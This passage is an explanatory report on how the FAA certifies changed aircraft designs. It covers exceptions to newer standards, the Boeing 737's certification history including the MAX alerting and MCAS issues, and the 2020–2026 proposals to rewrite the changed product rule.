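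The FAA makes a similar allowance for consistency. If a company adds a small section of fuselage, it will probably install a few more seats and overhead bins identical to those in the rest of the cabin. Applying the latest standard only to the new section may do little for the safety of the whole airplane, so the FAA may accept the standard that the rest of the cabin already meets.

This makes sense for a few bins, since a passenger gains little from a stronger bin in row 30 if the others stay as they were. But a manufacturer can make the same argument for every later stretch, and it becomes more persuasive as the number of old bins to match grows. The FAA doesn't say how long a "small" section can be. The Model 60's maker would have to persuade the agency that 15 feet counts as small and that the newer standard would add little to the airplane as a whole.

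### What the public can see

The company and the FAA normally settle exceptions in the G-1 issue paper, often in an appendix, where the company gives its reasons for each older version it proposes to use. Some recent standards have no older version. In the FAA's sample document, an applicant asks for an exception from section 25.1703, on electrical wiring, which has no counterpart in the airplane's existing certification basis. If the FAA agreed, the airplane would not have to meet any version of that section.

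The FAA grants exceptions without first inviting public comment, although it does invite comment on special conditions and petitions for exemptions. According to the FAA's Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee, administrative law's usual requirement for public notice doesn't cover exceptions because each one applies only to one company's design. Exemptions and special conditions also concern particular products, but the FAA's own procedures call for public comment on them, partly because the agency may reuse special conditions for other models. In 2024, Congress told the FAA to propose public comment on impracticality exceptions as well.

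Afterwards, the type certificate data sheet or the STC lists the applicable rules and their amendment levels, and the FAA should describe there any design feature on which an exception depends. For the freighter, a reader should be able to find that section 25.365 applies at Amendment 25-0, and perhaps a short description of the reinforced floor. The hole sizes, accident history and cost argument would be in the issue paper. The FAA removes confidential material from issue papers before releasing them, and the applicant has to be satisfied with the redactions.

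If a data sheet lists an old amendment level without the reasons, a reader can't tell why the older standard still applies. The part may be unaffected by any change, or the FAA may have decided that the newer standard was too expensive. Readers also can't tell whether a company chose a newer amendment level or had to meet it, because the FAA has stopped recording on new entries that a company "elected to comply" with a later standard.

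Records for STCs are less consistent. The documents are in an FAA online database, but no order specifies a standard format for a data sheet. The committee found that some documents describe the change so broadly that it is hard to tell which areas it affects. A company planning further work on the same airplane might therefore have to ask the STC holder, possibly a competitor, why an older standard applies.

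## The Boeing 737: fifty years of derivatives on one type certificate

The FAA approved the first Boeing 737 in December 1967 and has approved every later version as a change to the same type certificate, A16WE. Boeing followed the original 737-100 and -200 with the 737-300, -400 and -500 between 1984 and 1990, the Next Generation from 1997, and the MAX from 2017. The certificate's data sheet therefore shows how one design's certification basis changed over half a century. The European regulator likewise covers the whole family, from the 737-100 to the MAX, in one 118-page data sheet (EASA, 2025).

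The airplanes changed a good deal in that time. The FAA's *Type Certificate Data Sheet A16WE* (2005) normally limits the 737-100 to 113 passengers and lists a takeoff thrust of 14,000 pounds for each of its first engines. The strongest engines on the Next Generation produce 27,300 pounds each. The MAX 8, formally the 737-8, can carry 200 passengers, according to the FAA's *Special Conditions* for its lithium batteries.

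Boeing changed the 737 in steps, some of which look small by themselves. The MAX 8 has a maximum takeoff weight of 181,200 pounds, 4 percent more than the 174,200 pounds of the 737-800 it replaced and under the FAA's 10 percent threshold for a significant change. The new engines mattered more. They were larger than the old ones, and the FAA noted that Boeing lengthened the nose gear by eight inches to fit them.

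### How the standards moved

The table shows the main stages. The last row comes from the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The FAA commissioned this review of the MAX's certification after two crashes in which MCAS, new flight-control software, pushed the nose down.

| Version | FAA approval | Standards in the certification basis |
|---|---|---|
| 737-100 and -200 | December 1967 | Part 25 as issued in 1965, with six early amendments |
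| 737-300 | November 1984 | The same, but with about 80 sections at later versions, up to Amendment 25-53 |
| 737-600, -700 and -800 | 1997 and 1998 | Amendments 25-1 to 25-77, with 15 exceptions |
| 737-700C | August 2000 | Amendments 25-1 to 25-91, with 17 exceptions |
| 737-8 (MAX) | March 2017 | A mixture, from the 1967 standards to some issued after Boeing applied, with exceptions to about 40 rules |

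An "exception" on these data sheets can be any rule held at an older version, including one that covers parts the change didn't affect.

Boeing developed the 737-300 when applicants could still largely choose their standards. Boeing adopted later versions of many sections but kept the 1960s rules as the starting point. The FAA marks only one item on the 737-300's list, an engine indicator for rotor imbalance, as required under its old powers.

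The starting point for the Next Generation was Amendment 25-77, and the FAA listed the older rules as departures from it, although compliance with the changed product rule did not become mandatory until June 2003. Boeing also volunteered to meet 25 provisions issued after that amendment, including some on gust loads and lightning protection.

Eight of the Next Generation's 15 exceptions apply two versions of the same rule. For example, under section 25.1309, on equipment and systems, new and significantly modified systems had to meet Amendment 25-77, while the rest could stay at the 1965 version. That version didn't require manufacturers to show that catastrophic failures were extremely improbable, a requirement the FAA added in 1970.

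The MAX then started from the Next Generation's standards. In its special conditions for the MAX 8, the FAA described the existing certification basis as Amendments 25-1 to 25-77, with the exceptions listed on the certificate. Boeing couldn't return to the 1967 rules as a whole, but it could carry over a 1967 rule if the Next Generation had kept it and the MAX project didn't change that part of the airplane. A standard can stay in force indefinitely this way without anyone reconsidering whether it is good enough.

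A count of exceptions mostly measures how far current rules have moved from an old design. The FAA had issued many more amendments by 2012, so Boeing had more new rules to meet or avoid on the MAX. The MAX's larger number of exceptions therefore doesn't mean that it meets fewer standards than its predecessor. The FAA had already moved the starting point to Amendment 25-108 for the 737-900ER, a late Next Generation model.

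The date of Boeing's application fixed the MAX's "current" standards, but sources disagree on that date. The FAA gives January 27, 2012, while the Joint Authorities Technical Review gives June 30. The five-year limit may explain the difference, because the FAA approved the MAX 8 on March 8, 2017, about six weeks too late for the January date to count.

Unlike exceptions, which can let an old amendment level pass from one model to the next with little notice, exemptions are formal waivers of a rule that a company usually has to request again. The FAA specified that exemptions for earlier 737s did not carry over to the Next Generation, so Boeing had to request new ones, for instance on hydraulic systems.

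### Seats, a floor and a fuel valve

The Next Generation's seats had to meet only part of the two standards that the FAA set in 1988. The original version of the static-load rule still applied. Boeing accepted most of the new dynamic test, but the FAA's list for passenger and flight deck crew seats omits the paragraphs that limit injuries to the head and upper legs. Flight attendants got more protection because the makers of their seats had to report head-injury values below 1,000 and thigh loads below 2,250 pounds.

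Leaving out the head-injury limit spared seat makers the test they found hardest. It also removed much of the benefit, since a passenger who survives the impact but is knocked out can't get to an exit. The 2005 seat rule dealt with this for newly built airliners.

The Next Generation's passenger models kept the 1965 version of section 25.365 for their floors, the same version that appears in the FAA's freighter example.

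But the 737-700C, which can carry either passengers or cargo, has no exception for section 25.365. If its data sheet is complete, Boeing met a much later version of the rule within three years of the first Next Generation approval. Boeing had to alter the structure anyway to add a large cargo door on the main deck, so the extra strength may have cost relatively little. Whether a standard is "impractical" seems to depend heavily on what else the manufacturer is redesigning at the time, and new standards will nearly always look expensive in a project that changes very little.

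The FAA also let the Next Generation's auxiliary power unit fuel valve stay at Amendment 25-11, while every other powerplant control had to meet the current rule. The agency uses the same kind of valve, the same rule and the same amendment in its worked example of a good service record, though it doesn't name the airplane. The exception is fairly easy to defend because it is narrow and has a stated technical reason.

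The Next Generation's certification basis has no design standard for cabin ozone. The FAA relied on an operating rule instead, and Boeing gives airlines approved data they can use to show that their routes comply.

### The alerting system

Boeing's most disputed exception on the MAX concerns section 25.1322, which covers how the airplane alerts its crew to problems. A new version of the section, Amendment 25-131, was already in force when Boeing applied. The data sheet did not make clear which parts of the new version the MAX met, so the Joint Authorities Technical Review had to work this out.

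The MAX complied with the parts on identifying a problem, on ranking warnings and on the use of colour. Boeing met two more parts, on cautions and on letting pilots acknowledge and silence an alert, through design features recorded as conditions of the approval. That left three:

- advisory alerts, for problems that may need attention later;
- signals that reach the crew through at least two senses, such as a light and a sound;
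- protection against false and nuisance alerts, including a way to silence an alert when the alerting system itself has failed.

The third gap is the most serious. The MAX has sensors that measure its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the surrounding air. A faulty reading can set off a stall warning in normal flight, and the pilots then have to diagnose the fault while the warning continues.

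There is a reasonable case for the exception. The 737's federated systems share little information, so a modern central alerting system would require much more than a new display. Pilots who fly several versions would also have to remember which alerts appear on which airplane, and a mistake caused by switching between two systems could be dangerous. Airlines also value having versions that work alike.

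The argument from experience is weaker because, as with the fuel tank covers, a long service record provides little evidence about a rare failure. The failure here sets off several alarms at once, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review questioned whether certification adequately considered how multiple alarms and the startle effect would slow a crew's response.

The partial exception from the alerting rule also affected section 25.1302, which depends partly on that rule and requires cockpit equipment to suit the people who use it. The data sheet listed no exception for section 25.1302, which implied that the entire airplane complied, but the review found that Boeing had applied the section only in part. A regulator or modifier who relied on the data sheet would have overestimated how far the MAX met modern standards.

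### What the investigators found about the rule

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, chaired by Christopher Hart, a former head of the US accident investigation board, had 28 members from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. None of its FAA members had worked on the MAX certification. The team had only about five months. Its recommendations compile members' views, so not every member necessarily agreed with each one.

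The team found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the changed product rule. FAA staff had no doubt that the MAX qualified as a derivative that didn't need a new type certificate. In the team's view, the process worked for separate, well-defined changes but dealt poorly with cumulative effects, interactions between systems, and human factors (how people perceive and respond to the equipment). The main problem was therefore the rule and its guidance, and better enforcement would not have been enough.

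The best illustration is the link between MCAS and the angle-of-attack sensors. Section 21.101 covers a change and the areas it affects. Boeing hadn't altered the sensing system since the Next Generation, and MCAS didn't affect it, so the sensors fell outside the scope of the change. But MCAS relied on their readings, so a faulty sensor could now cause MCAS to move the airplane's tail, a much worse consequence than the same failure had before.

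Members recommended extending the rule to "areas affecting a change". This short amendment would greatly widen the rule in practice, since nearly everything that supplies power or data to a new system could affect it. Engineers might also have caught the problem using the FAA's existing guidance, but only by reading it generously, so it offered little protection. One question in the guidance is whether old findings of compliance are still valid, and an engineer could argue that a sensor's safety assessment no longer holds once the sensor's failure can do more harm.

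The team also criticised Boeing for submitting evidence for each change and its affected areas separately, rule by rule, and for doing most of its failure analysis at the subsystem level. Some Boeing engineers described meeting individual requirements without necessarily understanding the safety reasons behind them.

According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, the drafters of section 21.101 intended a "top-down" process that assumes the whole aircraft is affected until someone shows otherwise. That is hard to reconcile with the FAA's account in 2012, when it corrected the rule's wording because, it said, neither it nor applicants had ever worked that way. Transport Canada warned at the time that companies might judge each change by its effect on a single system. In hindsight, that warning seems sounder than the FAA's reply.

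The review also found that the FAA's guidance on substantial changes concentrates on large structural alterations and doesn't treat new software, or a new role for the pilots or mechanics, as substantial. The agency has no test for when a design's basic features make it incapable of supporting modern safety improvements. The review cited the 737's federated architecture as a basic feature that had shaped design decisions for over 50 years. Boeing could change nearly everything around that architecture without prompting the FAA to ask whether it was still suitable.

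FAA officials disagreed about how to apply the rule, and some complained to the team that the guidance was vague. The FAA had earlier postponed the rule to train its staff and make their answers more consistent, and that postponement had ended 16 years before.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* (2020), written by the committee's majority staff, covers similar ground. It separately discusses the changed product rule, the exceptions to it, crew alerting, and whether the MAX received a holistic review. It also describes the competitive pressure on Boeing. The technical review largely left out commercial motives, but they matter here because a company under pressure to deliver quickly has more reason to keep each change small.

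### The alerting deadline

In December 2020, Congress passed a law that, starting two years later, barred the FAA from approving any new airliner model, even a derivative, unless its alerting system met the current section 25.1322. The MAX 8 and MAX 9 were already approved. Boeing still needed approval for the shorter MAX 7 and the longer MAX 10, and had received neither when the two years ended.

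Congress waived the deadline for both in December 2022. In return, it required Boeing's future safety enhancements on existing airplanes within three years of the MAX 10's certification, as Air Freight News' *US FAA to review Boeing cockpit alerting system for MAX 10* reported. An FAA notice to operators explains that the law defines these enhancements as the changes to the alerting system that the agency approves for the MAX 10. They must include two features or their equivalent:

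- a synthetic enhanced angle-of-attack system;
- a means for pilots to shut off stall warnings and overspeed alerts.

These features address false warnings, the worst flaw in the old system. Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) acknowledges that pilots with an angle-of-attack problem currently must work through an extensive checklist, which the new system will simplify considerably. The compromise resembles an exception under section 21.101 with a compensating design feature. Congress gave up full compliance with the latest standard in exchange for a specific improvement to the whole fleet, including airplanes that the original deadline would not have affected.

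The FAA approved the MAX 7 on August 3, 2026, after almost a decade of review (FAA, 2026). The agency itself did or directly reviewed much of the work on flight controls, human factors and alerting. According to CAPA's *Boeing receives FAA certification for 737 MAX 7* (2026), it required updated flight-control software, changes to crew alerting and a redesigned engine anti-ice system.

The FAA approved the MAX 10 on October 20, 2026, and the deadlines for the rest of the fleet run from that date. The FAA (2025) had published its plan for enforcing them the previous December. From October 2027, a newly built MAX must have the enhancements before the FAA will issue its airworthiness certificate. Airlines have until October 2029, 11 years after the first crash, to modify the ones they already fly, according to AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*. Boeing's *Certification progress reported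 on 737 MAX models, 777-9* (2026) confirms that the company will fit the new angle-of-attack system in production and retrofit it to the existing fleet.

### A derivative with a younger certificate

Boeing's 777-9 is also a derivative, but the FAA approved the first 777 in 1995, about 27 years after the first 737. The original 777 had a central crew alerting system, so the 777-9 avoids the trouble that the lack of one caused on the MAX. Any older standards the 777-9 keeps will mostly date from the 1990s.

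The 777-9's physical changes are larger than the MAX's. It has new engines and a composite wing with folding tips, attached to a metal fuselage. Judging by the FAA's examples on composites, the redesign falls somewhere between a significant change and a substantial one. Certification has been slow even though the 777-9 is a derivative. In July 2026, Boeing was aiming for deliveries in 2027, seven years later than first planned.

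### The case for grandfathering

Letting a derivative keep its predecessor's older standards has safety advantages. Engineers know how a part that has flown for decades wears and fails, whereas a replacement may have undiscovered faults. Mechanics and pilots who know one version make fewer mistakes on the next. The MAX 10 shares much of its architecture with the other MAX models, which lets airlines use related maintenance procedures, equipment and parts, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10 as airlines prepare for deliveries* (2026).

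Commonality also spreads improvements, because Boeing can design the new angle-of-attack system once and fit it to every MAX. If each version had a different cockpit, the older versions might never get the system.

The other main argument is that a manufacturer required to meet every current standard may offer an improvement years later or not at all, and airlines will meanwhile keep flying the older model without it. The Next Generation met dozens of standards that the 737-300 did not, and passengers might have waited much longer for an airplane that met them if Boeing had needed a completely new design.

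In the FAA's *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Final Report* (2024), the chairs wrote that manufacturers want a rule that lets them keep improving existing products and predict how the FAA will classify a project. Industry members wrote most of the recommendations and have an obvious interest in the matter. But predictability can also help safety, because a company that can't tell whether an upgrade will trigger expensive new requirements may leave the old equipment in place.

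### The case against it

Exceptions can be sensible individually but not in total. The FAA considers whether applying one newer standard to one part of the airplane would be worth the cost. It doesn't consider the combined effect of 40 such decisions, or whether several old systems that are acceptable separately could fail together and overwhelm the crew.

Grandfathering also rewards a manufacturer for leaving systems unchanged. If doing so preserves the old standard and avoids new pilot training, engineers have a reason to solve a new problem with background software, even when a more visible redesign would be better. The paperwork for each change then looks modest, but the airplane as a whole becomes harder to understand.

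A part's service history is evidence of its reliability only in the role it has had. The angle-of-attack sensors on the MAX had a long history, but not as the trigger for MCAS. Even the industry-led committee acknowledged in its FAA report that manufacturers now integrate systems that used to be independent, and that the guidance was written without foreseeing how quickly this would happen.

On balance, the case for grandfathering is good for structure and simple mechanical parts, where engineers can usually tell what a change affects. It is much weaker for software, sensors and cockpit alerts, where a company can leave a component as it was and still change what happens when it fails.

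### What accident data can settle

Accident rates ought to help show whether derivatives are as safe as new designs, but the investigators didn't compare the two. The Joint Authorities Technical Review gave only an overall figure, a five-year worldwide average of one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights.

By the same calculation as for fuel tanks, a new model would need roughly 7.5 to 9 million flights without a fatal crash before anyone could be fairly confident that it was safer than average. The comparison is also difficult because airlines with different training and maintenance fly different models, and older types have often passed to poorer operators. Some airplanes are also hard to classify. The Next Generation is legally a derivative of a 1967 design, but it met most of the standards of the early 1990s, and counting it as "old" would give a different answer from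 counting it as "new".

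## The proposals of 2020 to 2026 for rewriting the rule

After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress told the FAA to rethink the changed product rule but did not amend its text. Section 117 of the December 2020 certification law required the agency to revise its policy and standards for amended type certificates, and to form an international team to address concerns about the rule. By July 2026, six aviation authorities had made recommendations and an industry-led committee had written two reports in response. The authorities mostly wanted to make it harder to keep using older standards, while the manufacturers on the committee mostly wanted to be able to predict how a regulator would classify a project.

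### What Congress raised and how the authorities answered

Congress told the FAA to consider two restrictions on amending type certificates. One would bar amendments once a certificate reached a fixed age. The other would bar them for certain design features, such as a new or revised flight control system. Either might have stopped Boeing from getting the MAX approved as a 737, since the 737's certificate was almost 50 years old and MCAS was new flight-control software.

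The FAA asked the MITRE Corporation, a research organisation, to study the age limit. MITRE also studied a proposal to replace exceptions with formal exemptions or findings of equivalent safety whenever a changed design didn't meet the latest version of a rule. After weighing the costs and benefits, it recommended neither, according to the FAA's *Changed Product Rule Recommendations* (2022). MITRE suggested identifying the standards most critical to safety and deciding how far a company could negotiate on each. That seems better targeted than an age limit, which would stop a company from modernising an old cockpit as well as from lengthening the aircraft again.

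The international team, the International Authorities Working Group, had members from the regulators of the United States, the European Union, Canada, Brazil, China and Japan. It met weekly from September 2021 and published its recommendations a year later. The group agreed with MITRE about the age limit but proposed something similar for individual standards. Whenever an authority adopted a new standard, it would decide whether to set a date after which no company could use the older version. European manufacturers had asked for a general decision of this kind before 2000, and the FAA had refused.

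The authorities also wanted to remove secondary changes from the guidance. The maker of the Model 60 would then need an ordinary justification for keeping the old standard on its longer hydraulic line. Under the proposals, each authority would also set up an advisory board to review classifications, because different offices were reaching different answers.

Their most ambitious proposals were to adopt objective criteria for identifying substantial changes, which require a new type certificate, and to measure changes from a fixed design. The FAA gave both ideas to a committee to develop.

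### Who sat on the committee

The FAA chartered the Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee in April 2024 and promised a membership "balanced in viewpoints, interests, and knowledge". Twenty of the 25 voting seats went to companies that make or modify aircraft, engines and equipment, including Airbus, Boeing, Embraer, Garmin and Rolls-Royce. Trade associations held the other five. No airline, pilots' union, passenger group or accident investigator had a vote, although airlines and a pilots' association had helped to draft the rule in the 1990s. Staff from the FAA and foreign authorities took part without voting, and the meetings were closed to the public.

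The members knew how the rule worked in real projects and could test each proposal against aircraft they had built. But they were also choosing the thresholds that their own future products would have to stay under.

### Measuring from a fixed reference design

A manufacturer can transform an airplane without ever making one very large change. Suppose it raises the maximum weight by 20 percent in each of three successive models. No model is more than 20 percent heavier than the one before, but the last is 73 percent heavier than the first:

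1.20 × 1.20 × 1.20 = 1.728

Whether the third step looks substantial depends on which earlier design it is compared with. The authorities concluded that section 21.19 originally called for comparing a change with the first certified design, or with a later one whose compliance had been completely investigated. The committee told the FAA that applicants had in practice compared each change with the latest approved version, as they do when they assess significance. Some hadn't considered section 21.19 at all. When manufacturers changed an airplane's basic layout, they usually treated it as a new product and applied for a new certificate without analysing whether the change was substantial.

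The authorities proposed measuring change from a reference type design, normally the configuration that first received the type certificate. A later version could become the new reference only if the whole aircraft met every standard in force on its application date, with no exceptions. A company could still develop an aircraft family for decades, but it would have to bring one member fully up to date before it could measure from a new reference.

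The committee was "generally not in favor" of a reference design different from the baseline product, but it drafted rules for one because it assumed the authorities would insist. The draft allowed one certificate to have several reference designs, because manufacturers often develop separate branches of a family. A later model could also become a reference design while keeping some older standards, if it met the safety objectives of the newest ones.

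It argued that companies may never try for a new reference design if they have to give up every exception to get one, and that the authorities would then see fewer complete investigations. That is plausible, and the FAA already offers a similar incentive by restarting the count of weight increases for companies that adopt current standards. But achieving a standard's "safety objectives" without meeting the standard is much the same as what companies claim when they ask for an exception. An applicant could therefore restart the measurement partly by relying on the concessions that the authorities wanted to limit.

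The committee also proposed a good deal of relief for existing products. Its draft of section 21.19 would not require a new certificate for:

- changes the FAA orders to correct an unsafe condition;
- changes needed to meet noise, emissions or fuel efficiency rules;
- derivatives for special uses, such as firefighting or carrying oversize cargo;
- changes for which a company applies within five years of the new rule;
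- any other change the FAA finds acceptable.

After the five years, a product already over the limit could still grow by up to 10 percent in each measured dimension. Its maker could also ask the FAA to accept an over-the-limit version as a new reference design, though the committee admitted it had not yet worked out what justification this would need.

Some of this relief is justified, because without it an old airplane already past the limit could receive a major safety improvement only if its maker started again with a new certificate. Companies had also invested in derivatives under the old interpretation. But the final item on the list has no stated limit, and the others would protect the oldest families for years, so the new measurement would mainly constrain designs that nobody has certified yet.

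### The dispute over a single number

Whether a change is legally substantial depends on how much of the old evidence a company must replace. The committee argued that a percentage limit on weight or thrust would not measure this, although it would be the simplest test and the committee accepted that it might also make decisions more consistent. A more powerful engine, for example, affects performance, handling and loads, but it may have no effect on the evidence for the doors, seats or most of the wiring.

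The committee supported this with past projects. Airbus had increased the weight and thrust of its single-aisle airliners by about 30 percent while changing little besides the fuselage length. Cessna had increased the weight and thrust of its 560XL business jet by up to 87 percent, and its length and wingspan by around 20 percent. In the committee's view, neither project had required a nearly complete reinvestigation, so no single percentage could suit both. The authorities had conceded that a cut-off could be unfair, because some designers leave more room for growth than others.

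These cases are weaker evidence than they appear, because they show that regulators didn't require new certificates, which is partly what critics of the rule complained about. Still, the spread between 30 and 87 percent suggests that a limit low enough to catch one overdeveloped family would also catch some fairly straightforward projects.

The committee's alternative has five criteria, and a change is substantial if it meets at least three. The table gives the version for transport airplanes.

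| Criterion | What would meet it |
|---|---|
| Basic layout or construction | For example, a low wing moved to a high position, engines moved from tail to wing, or an all-composite airframe in place of a metal one |
| Airframe dimensions | Any one of: fuselage circumference up by more than 20%, length by more than 40%, wing or tail area by more than 30%, sweep changed by more than 5 degrees, or certain changes to how the airframe fits together |
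| Systems | Changes that extensively affect the overall architecture or critical parts of the crew's interface with the airplane |
| Propulsion | Engines that work on a different principle |
| Thrust or weight | A change of more than 45% in either |

The committee based the numbers on past projects, its members' design experience and projects they expected in future. For instance, it set the length threshold at 40 percent after looking at one airplane that had been lengthened by 18 percent and another by 41 percent. This keeps the thresholds realistic but also means the test will tend to reproduce earlier decisions.

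In some cases the proposal would be more lenient than the existing guidance, which treats a change from four engines to two as substantial regardless of other factors. The committee pointed out that the four-engine Airbus A340 and the twin-engine A330 share an airframe and system architecture, so the difference between them meets only one criterion. The committee's second report, *Changed Product Rule (CPR) Aviation Rulemaking Committee (ARC) Addendum to Final Report* (2026), seems to contradict this, because it again gives going from four wing-mounted engines to two as an example of a change that needs a nearly complete demonstration of compliance.

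Under the test, a completely new flight control system would never require a new certificate by itself, which also answers Congress's question about flight controls. Such a system could meet only one criterion, and three are necessary. In one of the committee's examples, an airliner that received fully electronic flight controls, a new wing, new engines and a new flight deck met only the systems criterion.

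One revision in 2026 could weaken the test further. The 2024 draft of section 21.19 covered anyone proposing a major change, but the new draft covers only those proposing a significant change. If a manufacturer makes an airplane 44 percent heavier and adopts current standards for everything the increase affects, the significance of later increases is measured from the new weight. A further increase of 5 percent would therefore probably not be significant. The airplane would then weigh 51 percent more than its reference design (1.44 × 1.05 = 1.512), exceeding the 45 percent threshold, but the new wording would not require anyone to compare it with that design.

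### Two airplanes put through the test

The committee applied its criteria to 37 examples of changes to unnamed transport airplanes. None of the changes had been treated as substantial, but the committee judged that three would have met the new test. The table shows one of those three alongside an airplane that still would not have met it, and compares both with a much earlier version of the same family.

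| | Airplane A | Airplane B |
|---|---|---|
| Length | +19% | +41% |
| Wing area | +42% (exposed area +37%) | +40% |
| Horizontal tail area | +18% | +13% |
| Thrust | +91.5% | +109% |
| Maximum takeoff weight | +88.9% | +66% |
| Cockpit and systems | Separate instruments replaced with integrated digital systems | Electronic displays and many updates, but still federated |
| Criteria met | 3 | 2 |
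| Result | Substantial | Not substantial |

Airplane A keeps its basic layout and its principle of propulsion, so it doesn't meet the criteria for changes to those. It meets the criterion on airframe dimensions because its wing area grew by more than 30 percent, and one dimension is enough even though its length and tail area grew less. Its integrated systems meet a second criterion, and its increases in thrust and weight, both about twice the 45 percent threshold, meet a third. With three criteria met, its maker would have needed a new type certificate.

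Airplane B grew more in length and thrust, and nearly as much in wing area. It also meets the criteria for dimensions and for thrust or weight, but the committee described most of its systems changes as evolutionary and did not count them, so its maker could have continued on the old certificate.

Airplane B is probably the 737. The first 737 engines produced 14,000 pounds of thrust, and a 109 percent increase would bring that to about 29,300 pounds, close to the rating of the most powerful MAX engines. The federated cockpit also fits. If so, the 737 family, whose certification prompted the reform, would pass the new test because Boeing kept the architecture that the Joint Authorities Technical Review criticised.

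The committee could reply that this is the correct answer to the legal question. Integrated systems invalidate more of the old evidence than a series of updates does, so they require more new work. But a company that modernises its cockpit then moves closer to needing a new certificate, which it could avoid by adding to the old cockpit instead. No choice of percentages would remove this problem, because it comes from defining a substantial change by the amount of work it creates.

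The result is also less objective than it looks, because the percentages settle only the easy parts of the assessment and it still depends on someone's opinion of the cockpit. Airplane B had new electronic displays, engine instruments and stall warnings. A regulator might reasonably conclude that these extensively affected critical parts of the crew's interface, in which case the airplane would meet a third criterion.

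### A narrower meaning of "significant"

Many more projects raise the question of whether a change is significant, and the committee and the authorities disagreed mainly about how to define the terms. In 2024 the committee proposed that only a "product level change" could be significant, and defined it as a change that affects key characteristics and makes the product distinct from its baseline.

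The authorities replied in August 2025 that the definition was complex and imprecise. They expected it to add subjectivity and to change, perhaps reduce, the number of significant findings. They also noted that the wording seemed to require a change in both operational and design characteristics, when either should be enough.

The Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee accepted much of this. It said that it had never meant to require both, and it shortened the definition to "a change affecting the product key characteristics". A change that meets this definition may or may not be significant. The shorter definition deals with the complexity, but the committee did not estimate how many findings would change under it. The authorities therefore shifted their concern about numbers to the three criteria for significance, especially the "assumptions used for certification".

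Current guidance defines these assumptions broadly, with an open-ended list of examples. The committee thought people saw the phrase as a "wild card" that lets a regulator call almost any change significant. In 2024 it proposed treating the assumptions as invalid only if a change created new kinds of hazard for the whole product, or if the company could no longer reuse or extrapolate its old approach to showing compliance.

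The 2024 definition might change the result for the Model 50's three weight increases, which together are significant under the FAA's 10 percent threshold. The maker could argue that its old methods of testing and analysis still worked at the higher weight. If the FAA agreed, the increase would not be significant, whatever the percentage. The committee's examples include a weight increase of this sort and an increase in passengers small enough for the company to extrapolate from its old evacuation tests.

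The authorities objected to letting companies avoid a significant finding by reusing and extrapolating old data. The committee believed they had misread the wording, because a compliance "approach" meant methods and techniques, not data, but it still removed the word "extrapolated". By 2026 it wanted to tie the assumptions directly to the product's key characteristics. Its 2024 list of these characteristics included weight, operating limits, minimum crew, system architecture and materials.

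A list like this is easier to apply consistently, but regulators can't always say beforehand which assumption will matter. The FAA's current examples include pilot training, which would have to come under the more general heading of flight crew requirements. The committee's table for helicopters classes most cockpit software updates as not significant, on the grounds that software changes "generally do not introduce new aircraft level hazards". The table makes an exception for updates that affect how the crew uses the aircraft, but after MCAS the general statement seems too strong.

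### Ignoring later amendments

Section 21.101 requires the FAA to judge whether a change is significant in the context of earlier design changes and related revisions to the regulations incorporated in the type certificate. In October 2025, the authorities asked the committee to consider how amended standards should affect that decision, and the committee recommended that they have no effect.

Suppose regulators learn from accidents that a common type of fuel tank wiring can cause an explosion, and they issue a stricter standard. A manufacturer then proposes a modest change to an older airplane's wiring. On the committee's view, the change is still modest because only the airplane's design matters at this stage, even though the assumptions behind the original approval arguably no longer hold now that engineers know the old analysis was incomplete. The new standard can apply only if the FAA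 finds the old certification basis inadequate.

This makes classification more predictable, and it is close to existing FAA guidance, which bars staff from calling a change significant merely because a later amendment is important. However, the reference to revisions incorporated in the certificate appears to support restarting the count after a company adopts newer standards. If the FAA deleted the reference, it would need to preserve that practice elsewhere.

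### Tracing what a change depends on

The 2024 report also indirectly addresses the problem of the angle-of-attack sensors on the MAX. The committee proposed that engineers start with the functions of the whole aircraft and identify which ones a change might alter. They would then find the failures that could result and trace those failures to the systems involved, and then to any systems those systems depend on. They would repeat this analysis as the design develops.

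Applied to MCAS, this method might have led from control of the airplane's pitch to an unwanted nose-down movement, and from there to the sensors. It would achieve much of what members of the Joint Authorities Technical Review wanted when they suggested covering "areas affecting a change". But the method relies on safety assessments, and Textron Aviation pointed out on its ballot that most products did not have proper ones until 2012 or later. The method would therefore be hardest to use on old designs, where engineers are most likely to have forgotten why a system was considered safe.

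### Exceptions and public comment

Most of the six authorities wanted to abolish the exception for impractical standards. An applicant would then have to petition for an exemption, but a few authorities had limited legal power to grant one. Two of them proposed merging the exception with the one for standards that don't materially improve safety, and judging the applicant's effort instead of its costs in labor and money. The FAA report recommended asking for public comment on both ideas because the authorities hadn't reached a consensus.

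The committee supported assessing effort with a method from the General Aviation Manufacturers Association. The applicant would rate how much the new standard improves safety and how much of that improvement its design still lacks. It would then rate the work needed to redesign the product and show compliance again. For the freighter floor, the company would get explicit credit for the reinforcements it had already made. The public could also follow the reasoning without seeing confidential costs, though a rating of "high effort" may be no easier to check than an undisclosed dollar figure.

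Congress returned to the subject in section 344 of the FAA's 2024 reauthorization law, which contains the instruction to propose public comment on impracticality exceptions. In 2026 the committee responded that the FAA should describe a comment process in the preamble to its final rule. The process would also cover the compensating design features that sometimes accompany an exception. A preamble isn't part of the regulation's text, so the FAA could later abandon a process described only there more easily than one written into section 21.101.

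### The ballots

No member voted against the 2024 report. Twelve agreed with it as written, 11 agreed with comments, and two (Archer and Pratt & Whitney Canada) submitted no ballot. The FAA had asked the committee to record dissenting positions, but there were no formal ones. The main disagreement was between the committee and the authorities, who had no vote.

In its comments, Textron complained that the schedule was compressed, that the text had changed throughout in the week before the vote, and that members hadn't had time to review it properly. It warned readers that the literal wording might not match what members intended. The Aircraft Electronics Association, whose members often modify other companies' aircraft, thought the report concentrated on airliners and their manufacturers. It wanted more help for modifiers who have to assess a change without access to the original design data.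 Embraer expected the new system to be so complicated that everyone, including regulators, would need thorough training.

The General Aviation Manufacturers Association said that the thresholds for substantial changes should not prevent improvements to light aircraft already in service. Small companies had the same worry before 2000. The committee had already recommended leaving airplanes with nine or fewer passenger seats out of the new criteria until someone had studied the effects in more detail.

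### Where the rule stood in 2026

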